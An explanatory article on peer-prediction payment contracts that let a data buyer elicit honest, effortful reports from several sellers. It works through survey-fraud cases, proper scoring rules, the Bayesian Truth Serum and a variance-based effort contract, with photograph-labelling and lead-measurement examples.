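# Peer-prediction contracts for buying truthful, high-quality data from several sellers

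## What a data buyer cannot see

In a peer-prediction contract, one buyer pays several sellers for data and calculates each seller's payment by comparing that seller's report with the others' reports. Economists and computer scientists developed such contracts for buyers who cannot independently check what they buy. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 designs and calls the general problem "information elicitation without verification". The subject draws heavily on statistics and belongs to mechanism design, the part of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it.

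Data buyers are sometimes cheated for years. Staff at two American market research companies, Op4G and Slice, sold clients survey answers that they and their recruits had invented. *Third Man Pleads Guilty for Role in $10 Million International Fraudulent Market Survey Conspiracy* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, 2026) reports that the companies billed more than $10 million for tainted work between 2014 and the beginning of 2025, and that false data brought in about 90% of their revenue in the later years. The recruits were told how to answer screening questions and how long to stay on a survey so that their records would look real.

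Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) reports that the companies, whose clients included universities, often mixed genuine and invented records. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University who had hired Op4G for a study of mindfulness, asked the FBI agent on the case how much of the data was fake, and learned that there was no way to know for sure. His team collected all of it again, and the main findings held with slightly different numbers. This suggests that the results alone would never have exposed the fraud, which a whistleblower inside the company revealed.

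### The order of events

Most contracts in this literature follow the same sequence. The buyer announces and commits to a payment rule, a formula that calculates each seller's payment from the sellers' reports. Each seller then accepts or refuses. A seller who accepts decides how much effort to put into collecting data, and that effort produces a signal, which is whatever the seller observes. The seller then submits a report, which may not match the signal. Finally, the buyer pays each seller based only on the reports, because the buyer has no other information to use.

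In the model of Luo, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Parametric Prediction from Parametric Agents*, sellers first state their costs, and the buyer then tells each of them how much effort to make. She wants to predict something like an election result, so she can wait to pay until the true value is known. Someone who buys survey answers or image labels can't do this. Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2015) explain in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* that payment should depend on how far each seller's figure is from the truth, but the buyer will never learn the truth.

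### Two running examples

In the first example, a buyer has a large pile of photographs and wants to know which show a bird (label 1) and which do not (label 0). The two labels are equally common. A careful seller looks at each photograph and gets a signal that is right 80% of the time, whichever label is true. A seller who does not look can only guess and is right half the time. The buyer receives a column of zeros and ones in either case.

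In the second, three laboratories measure the concentration of lead in the same body of water. Each reading is y = x + ε, where x is the true concentration and ε is an error that averages zero. The variance of ε measures the laboratory's quality, with a smaller variance meaning better data. Cai and colleagues assume that effort reduces the variance, but that each additional unit of effort reduces it by less. Luo and colleagues assume specifically that effort q gives variance 1/q. For example, a laboratory might repeat its test q times and report the average, where a single run has an error variance of 1 in suitable units. Four runs would then reduce the variance to 1/4. If all three laboratories do four runs and report honestly, the average of their reports has variance 1/12. If they all stop after one run, the variance is 1/3, four times as much, but the buyer still receives three numbers.

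### Effort, skill and honesty

Suppose one laboratory's figure is far from the other two. The laboratory may have done one run when the buyer was paying for four, which economists call hidden action, or moral hazard. It may have poor equipment and have known this before it signed, which is hidden information, or adverse selection. Or it may have measured carefully and then reported a different number.

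The buyer sees the same odd figure in all of these cases, but the remedies differ. A bigger reward for effort does little to fix bad equipment, and carefully selecting the best laboratory is wasted if that laboratory then stops making an effort. Neither remedy helps against a seller who gains by altering the result.

Most models assume part of the problem away. Cai and colleagues assume that everyone knows how each seller's effort affects accuracy and, as Luo and colleagues point out, that sellers report what they observe, so only effort is hidden. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026) instead treat each seller's quality as fixed and private, and the buyer must pick the right seller. In *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng, 2020), the sellers already hold their datasets, so the question is whether they will hand them over unaltered.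 Luo and colleagues address effort, private cost and honesty together, but their buyer eventually learns the answer. Even without the question of honesty, hidden effort and private cost are hard enough to handle together that *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (2021) treats their combination as a model in its own right. A guarantee that holds in one of these settings may not hold in another.

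### The vocabulary of guarantees

A **prior** is the probability that someone gives to a fact before seeing any data, and a **posterior** is the probability they give it afterward. For a photograph picked at random, the prior probability of a bird is 50%. Out of 100 photographs, a careful seller will see a bird in 40 of the 50 that have one and in 10 of the 50 that do not. Of the 50 photographs in which the seller sees a bird, 40 have one, so a seller who sees a bird has a posterior of 80%.

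An **equilibrium** is a set of choices, one for each seller, such that no seller gains by changing only their own. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. A contract has a truthful equilibrium if honesty is each seller's best choice when the others are honest, but peer-prediction contracts can also have dishonest or uninformative equilibria.

A **dominant strategy** is a choice that is best for a seller whatever the other sellers do. If a buyer pays five cents for every label regardless of its content, a seller's dominant strategy is to label items without looking at them.

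The **participation constraint** requires that a seller expect to gain at least as much from the contract as from refusing it. If four test runs cost a laboratory 400 dollars, its expected payment must be at least 400 dollars. Chen, Shen and Zheng instead require that no payment be negative, whatever the reports. This protects a seller from owing the buyer money after an unlucky set of reports, but it does not account for the cost of collecting data, so it suits sellers who already own their data better than the laboratories. **Budget feasibility** protects the buyer. If the budget is 1,500 dollars, the three payments must total at most 1,500 dollars for every combination of reports, not just on average.

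### Why simple payments fail

Under a flat fee, a seller earns as much for reporting a coin toss as for looking at the photograph. Looking takes time, so a seller who cares only about money will not look. A flat fee doesn't penalize lying, but it has the merit of not rewarding it either. For this reason, Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, call equal payment "trivially truthful". They add that it gives sellers no incentive to collect more data.

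Paying per record, the natural correction, makes matters worse. Winker, Menold and colleagues (2013), in *A Method for ex-post Identification of Falsifications in Survey Data*, list the burdens of an honest face-to-face interview: working time, travel, bad questionnaires, sensitive questions and sometimes a risky neighbourhood. An interviewer who invents the interview avoids nearly all of these and risks only getting caught. If a completed interview pays 20 dollars, and a real one takes two hours while a fake takes ten minutes, an honest interviewer earns 10 dollars an hour and a dishonest one earns 120. Sellers of digital data can cheat with even less effort. They can generate records at random or with a fitted model, as Clinton and colleagues note, or submit the same records twice, which Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian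 Learning*, describe for payments that depend on the size of a dataset.

Some field evidence suggests that the form of payment matters. In *The Impact of Payment and Respondents' Participation on Interviewers' Accuracy*, Menold, Landrock and colleagues (2018) varied how they paid survey interviewers and found that those paid by the hour departed less from the prescribed routines and did better work. They recommend hourly pay, which makes sense for an agency that can partly monitor its interviewers' hours, but a buyer who receives a file from a distant seller cannot see how long the seller worked.

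A buyer who pays per record and then looks for fakes would probably miss some of them. Winker and colleagues tested detection under favourable conditions. They had 78 students conduct and record 710 real interviews, then make up another 710 in the laboratory, with a prize on offer for fakes that escaped detection. A statistical procedure looked for signs of invention, such as avoiding the "other, please specify" box. It flagged 61 of the 78 sets of invented interviews and 9 of the 78 honest sets. Winker and colleagues propose using it to decide whom to check again, and it is useful for that. It looks like a poor basis for payment, because it misses more than a fifth of the fraud and puts about one honest seller in nine under suspicion. Even a small share of fakes can do harm, because it may badly distort the relations between variables while leaving simple averages almost unchanged.

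A buyer who has some items with known answers can train a statistical model on each seller's data and pay according to the model's accuracy on those items, the test set. Chen, Shen and Zheng object that a biased test set rewards biased data. If all the buyer's test photographs show birds in daylight, a seller who also has photographs taken at dusk may earn more by leaving them out, and the buyer then ends up with a model that fails at dusk. Sim and colleagues also describe sellers who know the test set and discard whatever does not resemble it. In *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024) show in experiments that changes that make a dataset more like the test set, but less informative about what the buyer wants to learn, can raise its test score. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

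This objection has limits, because Sim and colleagues prove that honest submission maximises a seller's expected score under three conditions. The sellers must never see the test set, the score must be the logarithm of the probability that the trained model gives to the test set, and everyone must agree on a statistical model that really generates the test set. A buyer who can get such a test set should probably use it. But the laboratories' buyer has no certified lead concentration to compare with, and Op4G's clients had no list of what real respondents thought.

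### Sellers as checks on one another

The buyer can compare reports from several sellers. Their signals about the same fact are correlated, and the correlation shows up in their reports, so the buyer can count how often they agree without knowing any true labels. Two careful sellers who are each right 80% of the time both label a photograph correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both label it incorrectly with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. If one of them tosses a coin instead, they agree 50% of the time.

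Similarly, subtracting one laboratory's report from another's cancels the unknown concentration x and leaves only the two errors. If two honest laboratories did four runs each, the gap between their reports has variance 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If one stopped after a single run, the variance rises to 1 + 1/4 = 5/4. A single gap is weak evidence of skipped runs, but a payment that falls as the gap grows will on average be lower for the laboratory that did less. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the first payment of this general kind. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) describes it as an application of proper scoring rules, which are payments with the highest expected value when the forecast is honest.

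The method requires the sellers' signals to be correlated only through the truth, which means they must be independent given the truth. If a photograph shows a bird, for example, the second seller has an 80% chance of seeing it whether or not the first one did. This condition fails when two laboratories buy their reagent from the same faulty batch. Both get readings that are too high and close together, so a buyer who pays for agreement rewards the shared mistake.

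Chen, Shen and Zheng make the same assumption for whole datasets but acknowledge that it will not hold by itself. The buyer has to make it hold, either by enlarging the list of unknowns until it covers everything the datasets have in common or by removing the entries that cause the extra correlation. For the laboratories, that could mean treating the fault in the batch as a second unknown. Chen, Shen and Zheng also assume that the buyer can verify who the sellers are, since a seller with two identities could serve as its own peer. Luo and colleagues rule out collusion among their sellers.

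The peers must also have collected data themselves. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) includes a proof of this for normally distributed data with an unknown mean. If the other sellers submit numbers without collecting any data, the payment a seller can count on is the same whichever normal distribution the seller's own numbers come from. Made-up numbers then earn as much as real ones without the cost of collecting data, so that seller collects none either.

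## Paying a seller for predicting another seller's report

Careful sellers agree more often than careless ones, so the obvious contract pays a bonus for matching reports. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game on this idea in 2004. Two randomly matched players scored when they gave an image the same label. Lehmann points out that players end up guessing what most people would say. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, for example, does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

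The problem remains when there are only two possible answers. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser 2004, published in *Management Science* in 2005) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85% of its customers and a bad one 45%. A dissatisfied customer concludes that the product is probably bad, but still estimates a 54% chance that the next customer will be satisfied. If customers are paid for agreement, every dissatisfied customer should claim to be satisfied.

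Their solution is to pay for a forecast of the peer's report. The seller never has to write the forecast down, because the buyer derives it from the seller's own report:

1. Before any data come in, the buyer works out what each signal implies about a peer's signal. In the photograph example, a seller who sees a bird should expect a peer to see one with probability 68%. A seller who sees no bird should put that probability at 32%.
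2. The seller reports a label, and the buyer looks up the forecast that goes with it.
3. The buyer picks another seller as the peer and reads the peer's label for the same photograph.
4. The buyer pays the first seller more when the forecast gave a higher probability to the label that the peer actually reported.

The seller only has to report a label and trust the buyer to do the arithmetic correctly.

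### Proper scoring rules

In the fourth step, a poorly chosen payment rule can encourage sellers to exaggerate. Suppose the buyer pays q dollars, where q is the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual label. A seller who thinks there is a 68% chance that the peer's label is "bird" expects 0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.56 dollars from reporting 68%, but 0.68 dollars from reporting 100%.

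A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster no incentive to misreport. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy stated the general principle in 1956. A rule is strictly proper if the honest forecast has a better expected score than any other. Waghmare and Ziegel write scores as penalties to be minimised, so the sign must be reversed to turn them into a buyer's payments.

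The **quadratic rule** for two labels pays 1 − (1 − q)². With more labels, the usual form pays 2q minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. For two labels, this is double the first payment, minus one, so the incentives are the same.

The **logarithmic rule** pays ln q, the natural logarithm of q. This is negative unless q is 1, so the rule on its own produces only penalties. In the product example, the dissatisfied customer expects a score of −0.69 from an honest report and −0.75 from a false one, even though the false report is more likely to match.

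The logarithmic rule also works for measurements. Suppose the buyer of the lead data has almost no idea of the concentration beforehand, and each laboratory does four runs. The forecast for a peer's reading is then a bell curve centred on the first laboratory's reading, with a variance of 1/2. The logarithm of that curve is a constant minus the square of the gap between the two readings. A laboratory that skips runs earns less on average because its reading tends to be further from its peer's.

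Miller and colleagues compare the rules for normally distributed data. The logarithmic rule induces the same effort as the quadratic rule with about a fifth less variance in payments, but it puts no limit on how much a seller can lose. They see no clear reason to prefer one rule in general, though they advise against the logarithmic rule when some reports are very unlikely. For a buyer of labels, the quadratic rule seems safer because its payments stay within fixed limits.

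### Why honesty is a strict equilibrium

Suppose a seller believes that the peer will report a bird with probability p, while the buyer scores the seller on a forecast of r. Under the quadratic rule the seller gets 1 − (1 − r)² if the peer reports a bird and 1 − r² if not. The expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on r. It is zero when r equals p and lowers the payment otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper.

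If the peer is honest, p is 0.68 for a seller who has seen a bird. Reporting the bird sets r to 0.68, so the seller loses nothing. Reporting no bird sets r to 0.32, so the seller loses (0.68 − 0.32)² ≈ 0.13. A seller who has seen no bird but reports one loses the same amount. This holds for every seller whose peer is honest, so honesty by everyone is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who lies alone expects to be paid less. Any other strictly proper rule gives the same result, because it makes the honest forecast uniquely best.

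The argument requires different signals to imply different forecasts, a condition that Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. If both signals implied the same forecast, lying would not reduce the seller's expected payment. They prove that this happens only for exact combinations of probabilities that a tiny change would break. Even when the forecasts differ, though, the incentive can be tiny. If sellers were right only 55% of the time, their forecasts would be 50.5% and 49.5%, and lying would reduce the expected payment by only 0.0001 of a unit. Honesty would still be a strict equilibrium, but a seller with even a small reason to lie would ignore the incentive.

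The result also depends on the peer being honest. Under contracts of this kind, it is also an equilibrium for all sellers to report "bird" without looking (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*).

### Paying enough for effort

We have so far assumed that the seller has looked at the photograph. Sellers will look only if looking raises their expected payment by more than it costs them.

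When two reports match, the payment is 1 − 0.32² = 0.8976. When they differ, it is 1 − 0.68² = 0.5376. Careful sellers agree with probability 0.68, so an honest seller expects 0.68 × 0.8976 + 0.32 × 0.5376 ≈ 0.782. A seller who looks and then flips the label matches 32% of the time and expects about 0.653. A seller who guesses matches half the time and expects about 0.718.

Looking therefore adds only 0.0648 to the expected payment. If the buyer multiplies every payment by α, this gain becomes 0.0648α, which exceeds the cost of looking, c, when α > c/0.0648, or about 15.4c. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough multiplier always exists. They write the condition as α > c/(Z(1) − Z(0)), where Z(1) is the expected score after getting a signal and Z(0) is the best expected score without one. Stochastic relevance guarantees that Z(1) is larger, since a seller who knows more can forecast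 better.

If looking at a photograph costs a seller two cents' worth of time, α must be just above 30.9 cents. An honest seller then expects about 24.1 cents per photograph, twelve times the cost of the work. A seller who guessed would still expect 22.1 cents, so only about 2 cents of the payment depends on looking at the photograph.

The required multiplier rises very fast as the task gets harder. With balanced labels and sellers who are right with probability a, the gap is (2a − 1)⁴/2, which is about 0.205 at 90% accuracy but only 0.0008 at 60%. At 60% accuracy, if looking costs a seller two cents, the buyer needs a multiplier of 25 dollars to make it worthwhile.

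If the form includes a "not sure" box with a forecast of 50% attached, a seller who has not looked can state an honest forecast. This raises that seller's expected payment to 0.75 and halves the gap between the expected payments of sellers who have and have not looked, to 0.0324. The buyer would have to double α to compensate.

The buyer doesn't need to know c exactly, because overestimating it only makes the payment larger than necessary. In *Buying Private Data without Verification*, where the sellers' cost is a loss of privacy, a rough upper bound on the costs is enough. The example assumes that sellers care only about their expected income. A seller who dislikes risk may respond differently to the same payments.

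### Subtracting a constant

The buyer can subtract the same amount from every payment without changing how honesty, flipping and guessing compare. The table applies this to the two-cent photographs, with α set at 30.9 cents. Amounts are in cents per photograph, before subtracting the cost of looking.

| Contract | Reports match | Reports differ | Honest | Guesses | Looks and flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
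| Nothing subtracted | 27.7 | 16.6 | 24.1 | 22.1 | 20.1 |
| 16.6 subtracted | 11.1 | 0 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 22.1 subtracted | 5.6 | −5.6 | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |

The last contract costs the buyer an average of two cents per photograph, exactly what the work costs the seller. The buyer would add a fraction of a cent so that sellers strictly prefer to look at the photograph. But an honest seller owes the buyer 5.6 cents whenever the peer disagrees, which happens 32% of the time. If the seller labels hundreds of photographs and settles up at the end, the gains will usually outweigh these losses. A seller with only one item to report has no other gains to offset a loss.

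If no payment may be negative, the buyer can subtract no more than 16.6 cents. The expected price is then 7.6 cents, nearly four times the cost of the work. Miller and colleagues suggest that the buyer avoid this by collecting a deposit large enough to cover the worst possible loss and returning it with the payment. The seller can still lose money, but can't refuse to pay after seeing the result.

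*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the two-cent result. When payments may be negative and the buyer knows how the signals are related, the lowest expected payment that secures honest work equals the cost of effort for almost any set of probabilities. This payment leaves sellers no expected profit, which is possible only because they have no private information about their skill or costs.

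With at least three sellers, a buyer can keep the total payment fixed. Miller and colleagues subtract another seller's score from each seller's own, so that the resulting scores add up to zero. Each laboratory could receive 400 dollars plus its own score, minus the score of one of the other two, and the total would always be 1,200 dollars. The laboratory whose score is subtracted must have the third laboratory as its peer, because otherwise the laboratory being paid could gain by altering its own report to lower that score. A laboratory that knows its data are worse than the others' would expect to lose from this exchange of scores and might refuse to take part.

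The buyer can also add an amount that depends on the peer's report. Waghmare and Ziegel note that this doesn't change a scoring rule's incentives, because the seller being scored can't control the outcome. The adjustment helps when one label is rare. Suppose only 10% of the photographs show a bird and sellers are still right 80% of the time. A seller who sees a bird then expects a peer to report one with probability 38%, and a seller who sees none expects it with probability 22%. Both think the peer will probably report no bird, so a flat bonus for agreement would make sellers hide the birds they see. The quadratic rule, scaled for a two-cent cost and adjusted so that the lowest payments are zero, pays 64 cents for agreeing on a bird, 27 cents for agreeing that there is none, and nothing for disagreeing. The higher payment for agreeing on the rare label makes honest reporting pay better whichever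 label the seller sees. An honest seller expects about 22 cents per photograph, which is expensive compared with the two-cent cost.

### What the buyer must know

All these numbers depend on the joint distribution of the signals, which is the probability of each combination of signals a seller and a peer might get. For the balanced photographs, both see a bird 34% of the time, both see none 34% of the time, and each of the two ways to disagree has probability 16%. To calculate these figures, the buyer needs to know the share of photographs with birds and how often sellers err on each kind. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists this requirement as one of the method's two main limitations. The other is that dishonest equilibria often pay sellers more than the honest one.

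Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings, which seems reasonable for a website with years of reviews on similar products. This helps less with a new kind of data, and it can mislead if earlier sellers were not honest.

Suppose the buyer offers the cheapest contract, plus or minus 5.6 cents, but sellers are right only 70% of the time. Two careful sellers then agree with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so each expects to earn 5.6 × (0.58 − 0.42) ≈ 0.9 cents for work that costs them two cents. Sellers will refuse the contract, or accept it and guess, which costs them nothing. If sellers are right 90% of the time, they work honestly but earn about 3.6 cents, so the buyer overpays.

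Han and colleagues work out a similar case with labels of cats and tigers. Their cheapest contract assumes that reports are 90% accurate and that honest work costs 0.1, and it pays plus or minus 5/32. If accuracy is only 80%, the contract fails because the expected payment falls to about 0.056, which is below the cost of the work. A cruder contract that pays plus or minus 1 works for any common accuracy from about 66% upwards, but at 90% accuracy it costs 0.64 per report when 0.1 would have been enough. Han and colleagues describe the extra payment as insurance against the buyer's ignorance. They also show how to reduce it by requiring honest work to earn a chosen margin above its cost. No margin protects against every possible error, but each protects against errors up to a certain size and adds at least its own amount to the expected payment.

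A mistake about how common birds are does more damage. Suppose the contract still pays plus or minus 5.6 cents and sellers really are right 80% of the time, but birds appear in only 10% of the photographs when the buyer assumed 50%. A seller who sees a bird now expects an honest peer to report "no bird" with probability 62%, and so expects to earn more by reporting the same. The seller does better still by reporting "no bird" every time without looking. This matches an honest peer 74% of the time and earns about 2.7 cents per photograph, while looking and reporting honestly earns two cents, which only covers the cost of looking. The buyer could end up with a file in which all the sellers agree and no birds are recorded.

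A seller may also know something the buyer does not, such as that the photographs come from a bird reserve. That seller will disagree with the buyer's forecasts and may shade reports to correct them. Miller and colleagues recommend letting sellers report such knowledge separately, preferably before they see the item, so that the buyer can use it in the forecast. A seller who knows how others tend to go wrong is harder to deal with. If a photograph shows a bat that most people would take for a bird, an expert may recognize the bat but also know that the peer will probably report a bird. The contract pays more for using the second piece of knowledge. Miller and colleagues compare this to a yes-man saying what the boss is likely to think. They advise asking both questions, such as what the picture shows and what a casual viewer would take it for.

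Finally, what people see usually varies by degree, from a clear bird to a dark shape that might be one. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study sellers whose signal can take any value on a scale but who must choose between two reports. For several well-known contracts, they find that most of the equilibria that exist with two signals disappear. They use this analysis to design a more robust contract, in which the thresholds sellers use to choose a report are more stable. Miller and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They prove that if an item can only be good or bad, and higher signals are always stronger evidence that it is good, a buyer can divide the signals into intervals and get each seller to report the right one. But the buyer has to choose the intervals to suit the probabilities, which requires even more prior knowledge.

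### Asking the sellers for the forecast

The forecasts can come from the sellers. Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each seller gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. The buyer uses these predictions instead of a prior of its own.

The payment has two parts. The first is the logarithm of a ratio, which is the share of people who gave the seller's answer divided by the average share that people predicted for it. The average is geometric, so it is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the predictions. An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than people predicted. The second part is a logarithmic score for the seller's own prediction, which rewards the seller for predicting honestly.

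If a photograph from the pile in which birds are rare does show a bird, about 800 of 1,000 honest sellers see it and predict that 38% of the others will report one. The remaining 200 predict 22%. The average prediction is about 34%, but 80% of the sellers report a bird. Everyone who reported a bird scores ln(0.80/0.34) ≈ 0.85, and everyone who reported none scores about −1.17. A seller who sees a bird doesn't know in advance that it is real, but still expects a score of about 0.13 for reporting it and −0.31 for denying it. Under a plain bonus for agreement, the same seller would have expected to earn more by denying it.

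The buyer no longer has to know the prior, but the sellers must still share one. Lehmann notes that people in published datasets often have very different priors. The original version also needs many sellers. With four, the observed shares can only be multiples of 25%, which is a poor test of a prediction of 6%. Kong and colleagues point out that its formal guarantee requires an infinite number of participants.

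Later versions remove some of these limits. Lehmann describes one from 2012 that works with three or more sellers if the answers are yes or no. The buyer takes a second seller's prediction and shifts it up if the first seller reports a bird, or down by the same amount if not. The buyer then scores the shifted prediction against a third seller's report with the quadratic rule. Suppose the second seller predicted 22%, and the shift moves this to either 44% or zero. A first seller who has seen a bird has evidence that the second seller lacked when making the prediction, and so would consider 22% too low. The quadratic rule gives a higher expected score to the forecast closer to the seller's own belief, so the seller prefers the upward shift and reports the bird. Other versions allow more than two answers with as few as three sellers, and at least one of them also does not need a common prior.

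Choice-matching, a method from 2019, asks sellers a question whose answer the buyer can check instead of asking them to predict other people's answers. Each seller earns points for accuracy on that question and shares in the points of everyone who gave the same answer to the uncheckable one. Sellers then do best by joining the people who really think as they do, provided that answers to the two questions are related. Lehmann describes a study in Warsaw that linked what people would pay for solar panels to what they would give for planting trees. Only 54% of participants believed that the two amounts rise together, and about a quarter believed the opposite, so the incentive probably encouraged some of them to answer untruthfully.

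These methods suit opinions well because many people can answer the same short question, the answers fall into a few categories, and most people can guess what share of others would agree. *Bayesian Truth Serum*, an MIT laboratory page about the method, lists applications to artistic judgments, medical diagnoses and political forecasts.

A data buyer, by contrast, usually has few sellers and long reports. Three laboratories are too few for the original version, and a lead concentration can take too many values to sort into a handful of answers. Labels also have too many possible values when a seller delivers them as one dataset. A file of 100 binary labels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, about 10³⁰, and no seller could state a probability for each form of a peer's file. The buyer could ask for a separate prediction on every photograph, but that would double the number of questions, and the original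 version would still require many sellers per photograph.

The buyer in Miller and colleagues' method faces the same difficulty, because the buyer needs a forecast for every report a seller might make. Chen and colleagues say this is why standard peer prediction does not carry over to whole datasets. With datasets, there are far more possible signals, the relations between them are more complicated, and existing methods either require the full distribution or make assumptions that don't fit.

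## A contract that buys a chosen level of effort

A buyer of measurements can do without forecasts altogether. Under the contract that Cai and colleagues designed, the buyer compares each seller's number with an estimate made from the other sellers' numbers, and pays

c − d(y − f)².

Here y is the seller's report, f is the estimate from the others' reports, and c and d are constants that the buyer announces in advance, separately for each seller if necessary. For the three laboratories, f is the average of the other two readings. The logarithmic rule also led to a payment that falls with the square of the gap between readings. Cai and colleagues add a way to choose c and d so that each seller makes exactly the effort the buyer wants and receives, on average, exactly what that effort costs.

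### Setting the two constants

Let V(e) be the variance of a seller's error at effort e, and W the variance of the error in f. Effort is in units of money, so a seller's profit is the payment minus e. The two errors average zero and are independent, so the squared gap between y and f averages V(e) + W. The seller's expected profit is therefore

c − d[V(e) + W] − e.

The seller controls only e. A little more effort costs the seller that much money, and it reduces the expected deduction because V(e) falls. If V′(e) is the slope of V, which is negative, each extra unit of effort saves −dV′(e). The seller stops where the saving equals the cost, at −dV′(e) = 1. A buyer who wants effort e* therefore sets

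d = −1/V′(e*).

Since the returns to effort diminish, this equation has only one solution, and it is the seller's best choice.

The constant c then has to make the contract worth signing. The lowest value that satisfies the participation constraint is

c = d[V(e*) + W] + e*,

with W calculated on the assumption that the other sellers make their own target efforts. This c refunds the deduction that a seller should expect and adds the cost of the work.

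### The three laboratories

Suppose again that e is the number of test runs, that a reading based on e runs has variance 1/e, and that each run costs 100 dollars. The buyer wants two runs from each laboratory. The slope of 1/e is −1/e², so d = e² = 4. Each reading has variance 1/2, and the average of the other two has variance 1/4, so the squared gap averages 3/4 and the deduction averages 4 × 3/4 = 3. Adding 2, the cost of two runs in hundreds of dollars, gives c = 5. In dollars, each laboratory receives 500 minus 400 times the squared gap. Its expected payment is 200 dollars, which equals the cost of its two runs.

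Whether two runs is the right target depends on how much the buyer cares about accuracy. In Cai and colleagues' model, the buyer minimises the error variance of the final estimate plus the total payments multiplied by a weight η. If each laboratory does e runs, the average of the three reports has variance 1/(3e) and the payments come to 3e. The sum 1/(3e) + 3ηe is lowest when e² = 1/(9η), so two runs each is optimal when η is 1/36. A buyer with this weight would pay for 36 runs, or 3,600 dollars, to reduce the variance by one unit.

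With this variance function, having one laboratory do all six runs would be as accurate and cost as much as dividing them among several. But the buyer would have nothing to compare the laboratory's report with, so the laboratory would do as little as possible. The contract therefore needs at least two sellers, even to estimate a single number.

### Why the others' effort doesn't matter

In the formula for expected profit, the other sellers' efforts appear only in W, which the seller can't influence. Their efforts therefore change the seller's profit by the same amount whatever level of effort the seller chooses, and don't affect which level is best. The table gives a laboratory's expected profit in dollars under the contract above.

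| Runs the laboratory does | Others do 1 run each | Others do 2 runs each | Others do 4 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −200 | −100 | −50 |
| 2 | −100 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | −133 | −33 | 17 |
| 4 | −200 | −100 | −50 |

Two runs is the best choice in every column, so it is the only dominant strategy. This is a stronger guarantee than the strict equilibrium of the photograph contracts, where honesty was best only if the peer was honest. It also rules out bad equilibria, as long as effort is the only thing sellers choose.

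A laboratory can still lose money by signing. If its peers do one run each, as in the first column, its best available result is a loss of 100 dollars. Cai and colleagues note that a seller needs to know the others' variance functions to decide whether to take part, but not to decide how hard to work. Each laboratory can reassure itself that two runs is the dominant choice for the others too.

The buyer also pays no more than a dictator who could order each laboratory to do a certain number of runs and had to repay only the cost. No voluntary contract can do better, because sellers refuse any contract whose expected payment is below the cost of their effort. Under Cai and colleagues' contract, the laboratories do the runs that the dictator would have ordered, and their expected payments add up to the same 600 dollars. The buyer therefore loses no money by being unable to observe effort. Economists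 had a similar result for a single worker whose employer can observe the revenue, but the laboratories' buyer never observes how accurate its estimate is.

### What the buyer has to get right

All of this holds on average. If the errors are normally distributed, the payment to a laboratory has a standard deviation of about 424 dollars, more than twice its mean. About one time in five, the squared gap exceeds 1.25 and an honest laboratory that did both runs owes the buyer money. Cai and colleagues assume that sellers are risk-neutral, that is, they care only about expected profit. A small laboratory that sells one reading a year would probably want a premium for this risk, which would raise the buyer's costs above the dictator's.

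The buyer also risks going over budget. Cai and colleagues show that the method works for a buyer who wants the best accuracy within a budget. The buyer finds the targets by limiting the total cost of effort, which limits the expected payments but not the actual ones. With normal errors, the three payments total more than the expected 600 dollars about 63% of the time, and they reach 1,500 dollars if the three readings coincide. A buyer who must never exceed the budget has to set aside the sum of the three constants c, which is two and a half times the expected spending.

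The largest assumption is that everyone knows how each seller's effort affects accuracy. The buyer needs the slope of V to set d, and both V and W to set c. If only the seller knows V, the buyer has to ask, and Hu and colleagues warn that without verification sellers can have strong incentives to exaggerate their quality. Asking sellers how much effort they made is also difficult. *Incentivizing Truthful Reporting from Strategic Sensors in Dynamical Systems* (2020) considers a sensor that reports its own effort, and proves that a widely used form of payment does not generally make the honest report best for the sensor. A revised payment makes honesty a local maximum, which removes the incentive for small lies but not necessarily for large ones.

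The errors must also be independent. If the laboratories share a faulty batch of reagent, the contract even penalises a laboratory for switching to a clean batch. Suppose the fault raises readings by one unit and one laboratory switches. Its reading becomes more accurate but sits about one unit below the others', which lowers its expected payment by 400 dollars.

### Measuring at several points

Cai and colleagues wrote their contract for a more general task than averaging. Their buyer wants to learn a function, such as how lead concentration changes along a river. The buyer chooses the points, sends one seller to each, and fits a curve to the reports. For each seller, f is the value at that seller's point on a curve fitted to the other sellers' data.

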